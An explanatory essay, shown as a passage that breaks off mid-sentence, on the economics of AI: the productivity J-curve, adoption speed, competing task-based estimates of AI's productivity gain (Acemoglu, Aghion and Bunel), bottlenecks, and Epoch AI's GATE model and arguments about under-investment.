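### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how this kind of reorganisation can distort productivity figures. When a firm makes the complementary investment that a new technology needs, most of it counts in the statistics as an ordinary running cost, so the firm appears to produce less with the same workers. Later it produces more because of this unrecorded asset, and the gain appears in the statistics as higher efficiency. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

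The table shows an invented firm with a fixed staff that makes $100 million of goods a year. The firm buys an AI system for $3 million, and over the next four years some of its staff spend part of their time on reorganisation instead of making goods. The whole staff gradually becomes more productive. The table values the reorganisation work at its cost and leaves out the $3 million, which the statistics already count as investment.

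| Year | Measured output (goods) | Unrecorded investment | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $0m | $100m | – | – |
| 1 | $95m | $5m | $100m | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | $92m | $10m | $102m | −3.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | $96m | $10m | $106m | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| 4 | $108m | $4m | $112m | 12.5% | 5.7% |
| 5 | $118m | $0m | $118m | 9.3% | 5.4% |

After two years, output per worker seems to have fallen by 8%, although it has risen by 2%. The error in the growth rate depends on whether the unrecorded investment is rising or falling. In year 3, the firm invests the same amount as in year 2, so measured growth is nearly right. In year 4, measured growth is more than twice true growth because staff are going back to making goods.

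Measured TFP is still too high in year 5. The firm has put $29 million into reorganisation, and if that investment has to earn 10% a year, $2.9 million of the $18 million gain is the return on it. Because the statistics omit the investment, the whole $18 million appears as efficiency.

The firm in the example spends almost ten times as much on reorganisation as on the AI system. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), a Richmond Fed article, reports a similar ratio. It cites Brynjolfsson's view, based on past technologies, that each dollar of tangible investment leads firms to make $9 or $10 of intangible investment. Investment in data centres and their equipment was 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, so for the current boom to fit this ratio, firms would have to spend about 13% of GDP on reorganisation. They can hardly be spending that much when most of them don't use AI. Either the ratio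 doesn't apply to data centres, or most of the reorganisation, and most of the dip, is still to come.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse investments that have failed. The true-output column assumes that the reorganisation was worth what it cost. If the project had failed, the measured figures for the first two years would have been the same, and they would have been correct. A dip therefore isn't evidence that a rise will follow. Based on US productivity growth in 2025, Brynjolfsson thinks the rise may have begun.

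### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known version of the argument about AI in an essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They expect the transformation to take decades because it requires four kinds of progress that happen at different speeds:

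- **Invention** produces new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns methods into products that people can use.
- **Adoption** is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
- **Diffusion** here includes changes to social norms and laws as well as to firms.

Faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the other three. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made its test results look better but didn't help it detect sepsis in patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades because their cars could learn on harder roads only after proving safe on easier ones, whereas the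 program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

Mistakes can kill in both cases. The argument is weaker for programming, where a firm can often test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down. An AI system has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation, and this applies to an accounts department as much as to a hospital.

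In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later wrote that readers who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model might have misunderstood it. Their thesis is about what happens after a model exists, so the quality of any one model is weak evidence for or against it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless a discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

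The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes another exception. Some harms can spread faster than the economic benefits, because someone who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the pace of adoption to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, but they want to speed up that change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials become the bottleneck, so they ask whether regulators could make trials faster too. On this view, policy partly determines the length of the lag.

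### Why AI might spread faster

People who expect a shorter lag point out that factories had to install wiring to use electricity, whereas people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. AI also takes instructions in plain language, and Daly thinks this humanlike interface encouraged people to try it.

Some gains may need no reorganisation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare the electric dynamo with the light bulb. Better light made work easier and safer wherever people installed it, but once every workplace had it, it stopped directly boosting growth. They conclude that generative AI is more like the dynamo, with some features of the microscope, which made research more productive. They still expect firms to take a long time to absorb it.

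The strongest reason to expect a shorter lag is that AI may do part of the reorganising itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory floor, but an AI agent can map a firm's procedures, write the software for new ones and train the staff. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous writer theahura (2026) sees no reason AI couldn't do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing a job and use the recordings as training data.

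How much time this saves depends on which parts of the reorganisation are slow. Suppose a firm needs ten years to reorganise, six for design, software and training, and four for winning regulators' approval, negotiating with staff and waiting to see what goes wrong. If AI does the first group of tasks ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 4.6. Even if AI does them instantly, the total is still four years. Either total would be much shorter than the lag for electricity, but the economic effect would still arrive years after the technology.

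New firms could avoid much of this because they have no old procedures to replace. They can build a business around AI from the start, as manufacturers built new plants around unit drive in the 1920s. The lag then depends on how fast they take customers from older firms, which could be quick in software and slow in banking or medicine.

Being able to instruct AI in plain language may also help less than it seems to. Personal computers were general-purpose machines too, and David argues that this was part of the problem, because users had to adapt them to each task at their own expense. AI lowers that expense, but somebody still has to decide what the task should be. Daly mentions lenders that use AI to check documents in loan applications. They save time and money, but the process is otherwise unchanged, and she compares it to a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor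 and changes nothing else.

### Has generative AI spread faster than the PC and the internet?

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did, if an adopter is anyone who has used the technology. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. By August 2025, 55% had used generative AI, which Wells describes as ahead of PCs and the internet at a comparable stage.

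Older technologies spread even more slowly. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of American households and the telephone took about six. More recent technologies have generally reached most households faster, so AI's faster adoption is partly a continuation of that trend.

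But these comparisons count both buying an expensive early PC and trying a free chatbot as adoption. In the 2024 survey, 40% of adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which amounts to assuming that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think that generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC if we count hours of use, but they give no figure for the hours people spent on early PCs, so the comparison remains open.

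More recent figures show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey of American firms from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as sales, and that 57% of those firms used it in three functions or fewer.

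| Who counts as an adopter | Share |
|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at all | 62% |
| People who use it every week | About 55% |
| People who use it every day | About 15% |
| US firms that use AI in at least one function | 18% |
| US firms that use AI in four or more functions | About 8% |

The adoption rate also depends on which firms are counted and how they are weighted. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 88% for the organisations in its survey. So plain language and existing devices have clearly made AI easy to try, but on the Census figures firms are still far from the halfway mark after which, by David's arithmetic, the largest gains arrive.

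### What would show that the old lags no longer apply

The clearest sign that AI is raising productivity sooner than earlier technologies did would be faster productivity growth by the early 2030s across most of the industries that buy AI. The lag would then be about ten years, half the shortest one in the table of precedents. Faster growth at technology companies alone wouldn't be enough, because in the 1920s productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of manufacturing. A more capable model wouldn't be enough either, nor would more users, since people can use AI every week without changing how their employer works.

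Other causes could produce the same acceleration, as the end of mass immigration may have done in the 1920s. Economists could check for this as David and Wright did for electricity, by testing whether productivity rose most in the industries that had adopted the technology most fully, and whether that link strengthened over time. If productivity rose equally among heavy and light users of AI, the acceleration would probably have some other cause.

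Evidence about reorganising could come sooner. Researchers could record how long firms take, after first using AI, to redesign a main part of their business around it. If firms that started in 2023 needed five years and similar firms that start in 2027 need one, then either AI is doing much of the redesign work or later firms are copying earlier ones, as Britain did with electricity. To tell which, researchers would have to study industries where nobody has yet worked out a design to copy.

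The productivity figures may lag behind the change they measure. In 1995 and 1996 the official data did not show that American productivity growth was speeding up, and only later revisions showed that it had begun to do so before 1995.

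## The view that the total gain will be small

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little to output over ten years, even if firms adopt it wherever it is profitable. His argument is about how large the gain can be, whereas the electricity precedent is about when a gain arrives. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates what share of the economy's tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. People who reject his answer can still use his method to identify which estimate they would change.

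### Four numbers multiplied together

Of every $100 that an economy produces, Acemoglu takes $20 to come from tasks that AI can affect. He expects AI to be worth using in 23% of those, which leaves $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI cuts the labour cost by 27%, saving about 66 cents. The economy can then produce the same $100 of output with 66 cents' less labour. In symbols:

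TFP gain ≈ E × P × S × L

E is the share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI, P the share of those tasks in which AI is worth using, S the saving in labour cost, and L labour's share of the cost. Acemoglu's inputs give a gain of 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. His April 2024 draft had 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% accounts for the difference.

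The multiplication relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It applies to an economy with competitive markets, in which nobody could gain by moving workers or machines from one use to another. If the cost of a task falls slightly, total factor productivity rises by the percentage fall times the task's share of GDP. With many tasks, the effects add up:

Percentage rise in TFP ≈ sum over tasks of (share of GDP × percentage fall in cost)

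Suppose a task makes up 10% of GDP and becomes 1% cheaper. That frees labour and equipment worth 0.1% of GDP. In a competitive economy, an extra hour of work is worth about the same everywhere, so the freed labour and equipment add about 0.1% to output wherever they are used next.

This reasoning works for small changes because the task's share of GDP barely changes. If the task became 90% cheaper, its share could shrink or grow a great deal, and multiplying by the original 10% share could give a badly wrong result.

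Acemoglu's total of 0.66% is small relative to the economy, but US GDP is about $30 trillion, so the gain amounts to about $200 billion a year.

### The same formula with a result ten times larger

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table compares the two sets of inputs, as listed in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column of the table shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% would become if he replaced only that row's input with Aghion and Bunel's.

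| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **About 10** | |

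Exposure matters most to these estimates. Acemoglu's 20% is based on the work of Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 judged task by task where language models could save a lot of time. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks involved. The 60% is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

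Both estimates base the share of tasks worth automating on Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. At the prices of the time, American firms would have saved money by using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80%.

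To estimate savings, Acemoglu averages a 40% gain for writers and a 14% gain for customer-service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56% gain for programmers, which Acemoglu had excluded because the experiment tested too narrow a task. They also use a 25% gain for customer-service staff, the level reached after a few months, so their three figures average 40%.

Aghion and Bunel then treat a 40% rise in productivity as a 40% fall in cost, but a worker who produces 40% more per hour costs only 29% less per unit of output. Correcting this lowers their total from 6.8% to 4.9%, still more than seven times Acemoglu's.

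They also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points for the annual gain. The low end uses the lowest plausible value of every input, and the high end uses the highest. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of this range. They separately consider what would happen if AI had as large an effect as earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread in Europe and by 0.8 when computers and the internet spread in the United States. This assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is much of what Acemoglu disputes.

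### Which inputs have 2026 models overtaken?

Both estimates are out of date because they rely on studies of AI tools from 2023 or earlier. Acemoglu's exposure figure of 20% is the more outdated and is now hard to defend, because models that answered questions in 2023 can now carry out long jobs as agents and so affect more tasks. Arnon (2025) estimates in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that generative AI could substantially affect work that makes up 40% of GDP. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60% may still be too high.

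Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of AI-exposed tasks would be worth automating was cautious even in 2024, since it implied that AI would not get meaningfully cheaper for ten years. However, cheaper computing doesn't reduce the cost of fitting AI into a firm's software and procedures. Most American firms don't yet use AI in any business function, so a fairly low figure could still turn out to be right.

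The saving per task is harder to judge. The International Center for Law & Economics reports studies in which AI cut task time by 15% to more than 50%. Acemoglu had warned that early experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with clear measures of success, and that AI would do worse at tasks that depend on context and lack such measures. He lowered his estimate further for that reason. METR's study of older agents partly supports him, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' bug fixes that passed the automated test.

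We can roughly update Acemoglu's formula by raising exposure from 20% to Arnon's 40%, which doubles the total gain to 1.3%. Also raising the share worth automating to 50% brings the gain to 2.9%, more than four times Acemoglu's estimate but less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. Arnon's own model gives a 1.5% gain by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055, so a forecaster can accept much wider exposure than Acemoglu does and still expect a small gain.

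Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model of the same kind in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. They don't say how likely each of their three scenarios is.

| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of that work done with AI | Productivity gain where AI is used | TFP gain by 2030 | GDP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 35% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
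| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 57% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 123% | 13.4% | 32% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI also makes it profitable to build more equipment, which the TFP formula excludes. Even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain in six years.

In the extreme scenario, multiplying the four inputs together as Acemoglu does gives a gain of 14.4%, close to the model's 13.4%. So his forecast is small because his inputs are small, not because he uses an approximation meant for small changes.

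### Software engineering on its own

AI has advanced further in programming than in any other paid work, so programming is a natural place to look for a large effect. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, September 2026) examines how much AI adds to the economy through software engineering alone. Any such estimate depends on the size of the occupation and how much AI increases each engineer's output of useful software.

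The second quantity depends heavily on what one counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and finished releases by 30%. The researchers also found that more new apps appeared, but people's total use of apps didn't rise.

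Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that some of the extra code gets held up in review. They had records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding became more productive, but output rose by less than one would expect from the coding gains. When firms used agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

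If software engineers' pay were 1% of GDP, the task-based formula would imply that a 30% rise in output per engineer lowers the labour cost of each unit by 23% and adds 0.23% to TFP. A 180% rise would lower that cost by 64% and add 0.64%, almost Acemoglu's total for the whole economy. Using the larger figure would be a mistake because it applies the saving on writing code to everything engineers do, including review and testing.

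A saving of 23% is also close to Acemoglu's 27%. So in the occupation that AI has changed most, his figure looks badly out of date for writing code but about right for releasing software. Releases are a crude measure, since a release can be larger or better than the one before. TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, describes careful case studies in which software per developer rose by 30%, 50% or more. Firms may also learn to review code faster, perhaps with AI, in which case the 30% rise in releases would understate the eventual effect.

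### New tasks, faster research and better AI

Acemoglu's formula counts savings on work that people already do. A similar estimate for computers in 1960 might have counted savings on payroll processing but missed cash machines and internet routers, which Baily and colleagues list among the products that followed the computer. Each such product gives productivity growth another temporary boost, and a series of overlapping boosts can last for decades.

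*Contra Acemoglu on AI* bases its criticism on Acemoglu's own list of four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate includes only two of them, automating tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It leaves out improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks. Acemoglu argues that some new tasks will be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, and that these could add to GDP while making people worse off. That is a good reason to separate GDP from welfare, but it doesn't justify assuming that useful new tasks will be worth nothing.

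The formula can account for better AI only if the forecaster keeps raising the inputs. A forecaster who applies savings measured with this year's model to the next ten years is assuming that AI will stop improving. Such measurements can quickly become outdated. In programming, the measured effect on code changes rose from 40% to 180% within a few generations of tools.

Faster research may be the largest omission. Growth returns to its old rate once AI has made a given set of tasks cheaper, but it could stay higher if AI also makes new ideas easier to find. Aghion and Bunel left this effect out and said their estimate could be a lower bound for that reason.

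Some evidence suggests that research at AI companies has sped up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming each line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

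Korinek and colleagues nevertheless find that AI's effect on research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. In their model, research still needs physical work, such as running experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. Extra ideas also accumulate slowly, so four years isn't long enough for them to matter much. But the model leaves out some of the ways faster research could improve automation, and Korinek and colleagues call their result a likely lower bound. Kwa's calculation concerns the research most likely to have that effect, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

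### One task made free and another unchanged

Economists who expect modest gains often answer these objections with the bottleneck argument that Yudkowsky applied to GDP. Suppose a firm sells safety reports, each of which takes five hours to draft and five to check. Its ten employees work a total of 400 hours a week and finish 40 reports. Then AI becomes able to draft reports instantly for free. The firm now finishes 80 reports a week if everyone can switch to checking, but still only 40 if the five people who used to draft can't check. In both cases, a better drafting system wouldn't increase output any further.

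Most production is more flexible than that. A firm with free drafts might order several versions of each report and need less checking. The elasticity of substitution measures this flexibility. An elasticity of zero means the two tasks must stay in fixed proportions, as in the example. The tasks are poor substitutes if it is below one and good substitutes if it is above one. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the whole economy, though published estimates fall on both sides of one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the GitHub study, puts the elasticity between AI and human effort in software at 0.25.

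In the next table, AI can do half of all work, measured by cost. The other half doesn't change, and workers can move freely between the two. The figures show total output as a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI's half costs half as much | One tenth as much | One hundredth as much | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
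| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 51 | No limit |

The elasticity barely matters when AI halves the cost of the work it does, so people who disagree about bottlenecks should make nearly the same forecast. But if AI does that work at no cost, the elasticity determines whether output doubles or grows without limit.

Hulten's theorem implies that a small fall in the cost of some work raises output in proportion to that work's share of total spending. If AI's work starts at half of spending and the elasticity of substitution between it and other work is 0.5, its share falls to 24% once it costs a tenth as much, and to 9% once it costs a hundredth as much. Each further 1% fall in its cost therefore adds less to output. AI could do an enormous amount of work and still account for a small part of GDP, because people would spend most of their money on whatever remained slow and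 expensive.

The bottleneck argument is a strong reply to forecasts of explosive growth, but it gives little support to a total as small as Acemoglu's 0.66%. In his estimate, AI affects 4.6% of the economy (23% of 20%). If that work became completely free, output would rise by about 5% with an elasticity of substitution of zero and by about 10% with an elasticity of 0.5. If Arnon's 40% became free, the rises would be 67% and 178%. Bottlenecks therefore allow gains far larger than Acemoglu's. His total is small because he expects AI to affect few tasks and save a moderate amount on each.

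The limit also depends on some necessary work staying slow. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI as machines taking over a widening range of tasks, and considers whether growth could eventually become explosive, which the paper calls a singularity. Epoch AI's GATE model, in which AI can eventually take over all work, predicts very fast growth. Korinek and colleagues rule out such growth by assuming that AI affects only cognitive work and that robots don't advance rapidly. They end their scenarios in 2030, largely because that assumption becomes less safe with time.

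## The case that too little is invested in AI

People who say the world invests too little in AI usually rely on one of three arguments. In the GATE model, built by the research group Epoch AI, the optimal investment is many times the actual amount. Economists who study innovation find that inventors collect only a small part of the value they create, which gives them too little reason to invest. And some forecasters think investors underestimate what AI will do.

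### How GATE arrives at $25 trillion

The benevolent planner in GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary equipment, computing hardware, and research into better chips and algorithms. Spending on hardware and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The planner uses some of this compute to train larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest to run them as "digital workers". The digital workers raise output, and the planner can spend part of the extra output on more compute.

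In *GATE*, AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start of 2025. It can do all of them once someone trains a system with about 10^36.5 operations, some 60 billion times as many as in the largest training run as of that date. Better algorithms count towards the total, and giving a system more computation on each task can substitute for up to about 300 times more training. Tasks in the model substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't do limit growth. Even so, Epoch AI found that growth could pass 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks.

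The planner invests so heavily because full automation would be so valuable. A system that could do all the work for which people now earn $50 trillion a year would be worth at least a comparable sum. Suppose that spending $25 trillion now would bring full automation one year sooner, and that the extra year is worth $50 trillion. At a 5% annual discount rate, that year is worth $31 trillion today if it comes ten years from now, which is more than the investment, but only $24 trillion if it comes fifteen years from now, which is less. The case for a huge investment therefore depends on how near full automation is and how much sooner the money would bring it.

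Labour income is also an imperfect measure of what society would gain. If an AI system replaces an employee at the same cost, the employee's income goes to someone else, and society gains only if the system or the employee produces something extra. But the planner can run many more digital workers than there are people, so output could rise by far more than $50 trillion.

GATE makes haste expensive. Chip factories take about two years to build, so a sudden rush for hardware mostly raises its price. The model represents this with a formula in which x is the hardware added in a year, as a share of the existing stock:

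Price relative to normal = [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8x

| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Price relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

The default model's $25 trillion figure already accounts for these costs. Suppose the world's AI hardware would cost $500 billion to buy at normal prices. A planner who spent money on hardware at a rate of $25 trillion a year would at first get equipment worth only about $870 billion a year at those prices. So even if the model were right, the best policy would be to pay very high prices to build somewhat faster, not to build anything like $25 trillion worth of data centres at today's prices.

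### What changes the result, and what doesn't

Epoch AI's researchers tried to lower GATE's investment figure. They first had the model's planner count only a tenth of the benefit of research, as a company might if rivals could copy its discoveries. Investment in 2025 barely changed, because research in GATE has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget speeds up efficiency gains by only 10%. GATE's large figure therefore has little to do with spillovers from research.

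When the model's planner is also unsure whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, with even odds either way, AI investment falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. That is still about 40 times what the five largest hyperscalers spent on all capital projects in 2025. If displaced workers also can't move to other tasks, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

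But a planner who gives full automation an even chance is far more optimistic than most economists. The launch post for *GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI replace people at every task without needing robots or other equipment, which produces some unrealistic results. On Empiricrafting's podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the least favourable settings the online version would accept and still got growth of 10% a year by 2030. Because the model produces a takeoff even with those settings, it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

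Some critics think GATE is too cautious. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the model, AI safety researcher Greenblatt objects that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than any human. Its extreme scenario was much slower than the one he considers most likely. If he is right, spending now might bring automation forward by more than GATE assumes, but AI that improves mainly by rewriting its own software might also need less money.

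The economist Ben Golub reviewed GATE for Epoch AI and thought any economist studying the subject should read it. He objected that it holds constant how well people and AI complement each other, when an AI system that assists an expert today may supervise that expert later. He also pointed out that, apart from research spillovers, the model's planner would choose the same investment as a market in which people could insure against every relevant risk. Since spillovers hardly affect the result and uncertainty explains only part of the gap between the model's investment and actual investment, there must be a serious error either in investors' judgment or in the model.

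Epoch AI's researchers say they can't identify the main cause of the gap. They suggest regulation, taxes, uncertainty about robots and investors' conformism as possible causes, and accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. They still think the result should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that investment is too low. That shift should be small, because GATE shows that enormous spending would make sense if full automation were likely and money could speed it up, and sceptics dispute both conditions.

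Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the numbers are unreliable and aren't its forecasts. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. Normal growth in 2027 wouldn't refute the model, however, because the 23% depends on investment that the world hasn't made.

### Why inventors keep so little

The usual economic argument for under-investment is that someone who discovers a better way to train an AI system pays for the research, but others can use the idea for free. Rivals copy it, engineers take it with them to new jobs, and companies pass the savings on to customers as they compete. This argument doesn't require AI to cause explosive growth.

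The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as profit over roughly the previous half-century. He counted only profit beyond the normal return on investment, so an innovator could recover every cost and still be counted as keeping very little, though people often quote the figure as if inventors lost money on the other 98%. Under-investment depends on how many projects nobody starts because the expected income wouldn't cover the cost, and an average share of the value doesn't show how many of those there are.

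In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers calculated the social return to research without tracing individual inventions. If the United States stopped all research and development for one year, it would save 2.7% of GDP. If research is the source of all growth in income per person, about 1.8% a year, income in every later year would be 1.8% lower than otherwise. At an interest rate of 5%, that permanent loss has a present value of 1.8 ÷ 0.05 = 36% of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar of research.

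The assumptions are easy to change:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, with immediate benefits | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive ten years later | $8.20 |
| Research causes half of growth | $6.70 |
| Research causes half of growth, and benefits arrive ten years later | $4.10 |

Jones and Summers found it hard to estimate a return below $4 per dollar spent on research under any reasonable assumptions. Including better health and benefits to other countries could raise the return above $20. Their method compares all growth with all research spending, so it already accounts for failed projects, duplicated work and profits taken from rivals.

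Those stolen profits could mean that companies do too much research. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in a 2013 study of American firms between 1981 and 2001. They used the fields in which firms held patents to measure how close their technologies were, and the industries in which they sold to measure how closely they competed. A firm became more productive when its technological neighbours did more research, but lost market value when its competitors did. The first effect was much larger. They estimated the social return to research at 55% a year and the private return at 21%, so firms did too little research over that period, even though they took business from one another.

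### Do the averages apply to AI?

These studies are about research, but much of the money going into AI buys buildings and chips. The spillover argument is much stronger for AI companies' research budgets than for their data centres, because a competitor can copy an algorithm but has to pay to use someone else's chips.

By the Jones–Summers arithmetic, a year of American data-centre investment, at 1.4% of GDP, covers its cost if it produces lasting knowledge that permanently raises output by at least 0.07%. But GATE assumes that computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity each year. If the benefits fade at the same rate, output has to rise by at least 0.49% initially to cover the cost.

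The productivity growth that Acemoglu forecasts, just under 0.07 percentage points a year, would therefore roughly cover the cost if the money creates lasting knowledge, but would fall well short if it creates only hardware. The 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel estimate would cover the cost either way. The comparison is rough, because total factor productivity leaves out the output that the new equipment adds. But it shows that someone who accepts the very high social return to research could still think AI investment is about right, or too high.

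Rapid copying should widen the gap between private and social returns. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of AI models each year. Suppose a new ability earns its developer $3 billion in the first year, and competition then lowers its price as fast as its cost falls. If use stays constant, the developer earns $1 billion in the second year, $330 million in the third, and about $4.5 billion in all. Users keep the ability permanently, and most of its value becomes consumer surplus. In practice, people use more as the price falls, so revenue would shrink more slowly.

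So far the leading American AI companies have kept most of their customers. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI use open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The share among businesses is similarly low, though customers of some specialised services have been moving to open models quickly. Companies that keep their customers can collect more of the value they create, which weakens the case that they invest too little.

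Copying also implies that much of what a company invents would soon have appeared anyway. Suppose an improvement costs $2 billion to develop and is worth $10 billion a year to society. If a rival would have found it six months later, the company's work is worth $5 billion. If the rival was only two months behind, the work is worth $1.7 billion, less than it cost. The average return to AI research could be as high as Jones and Summers found for research in general, even if an extra dollar spent by the fifth company in the race had a negative return.

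Benzell and Fradkin disagree about whether the waste from duplicated work outweighs the benefits companies can't collect. Benzell would divide the leading laboratories' training spending by five to allow for duplication. Fradkin guesses that the benefits are larger, and the Bloom study supports him for older industries. Neither Benzell nor Fradkin has an estimate for AI.

Golub raises a different doubt, that AI research may cause harm its developers don't bear, such as by making dangerous weapons easier to obtain. The older averages came from research that rarely caused harm on that scale. If such harms are large enough, the social return to some AI research is lower than the private return, and the standard argument for more investment would instead support less.

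### Interest rates as a test of what investors believe

If investors underestimate AI, companies will find it too hard to raise money for it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking for investors' beliefs in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. To persuade them to lend, borrowers would have to offer a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone would also save less. In the simplest version of the theory:

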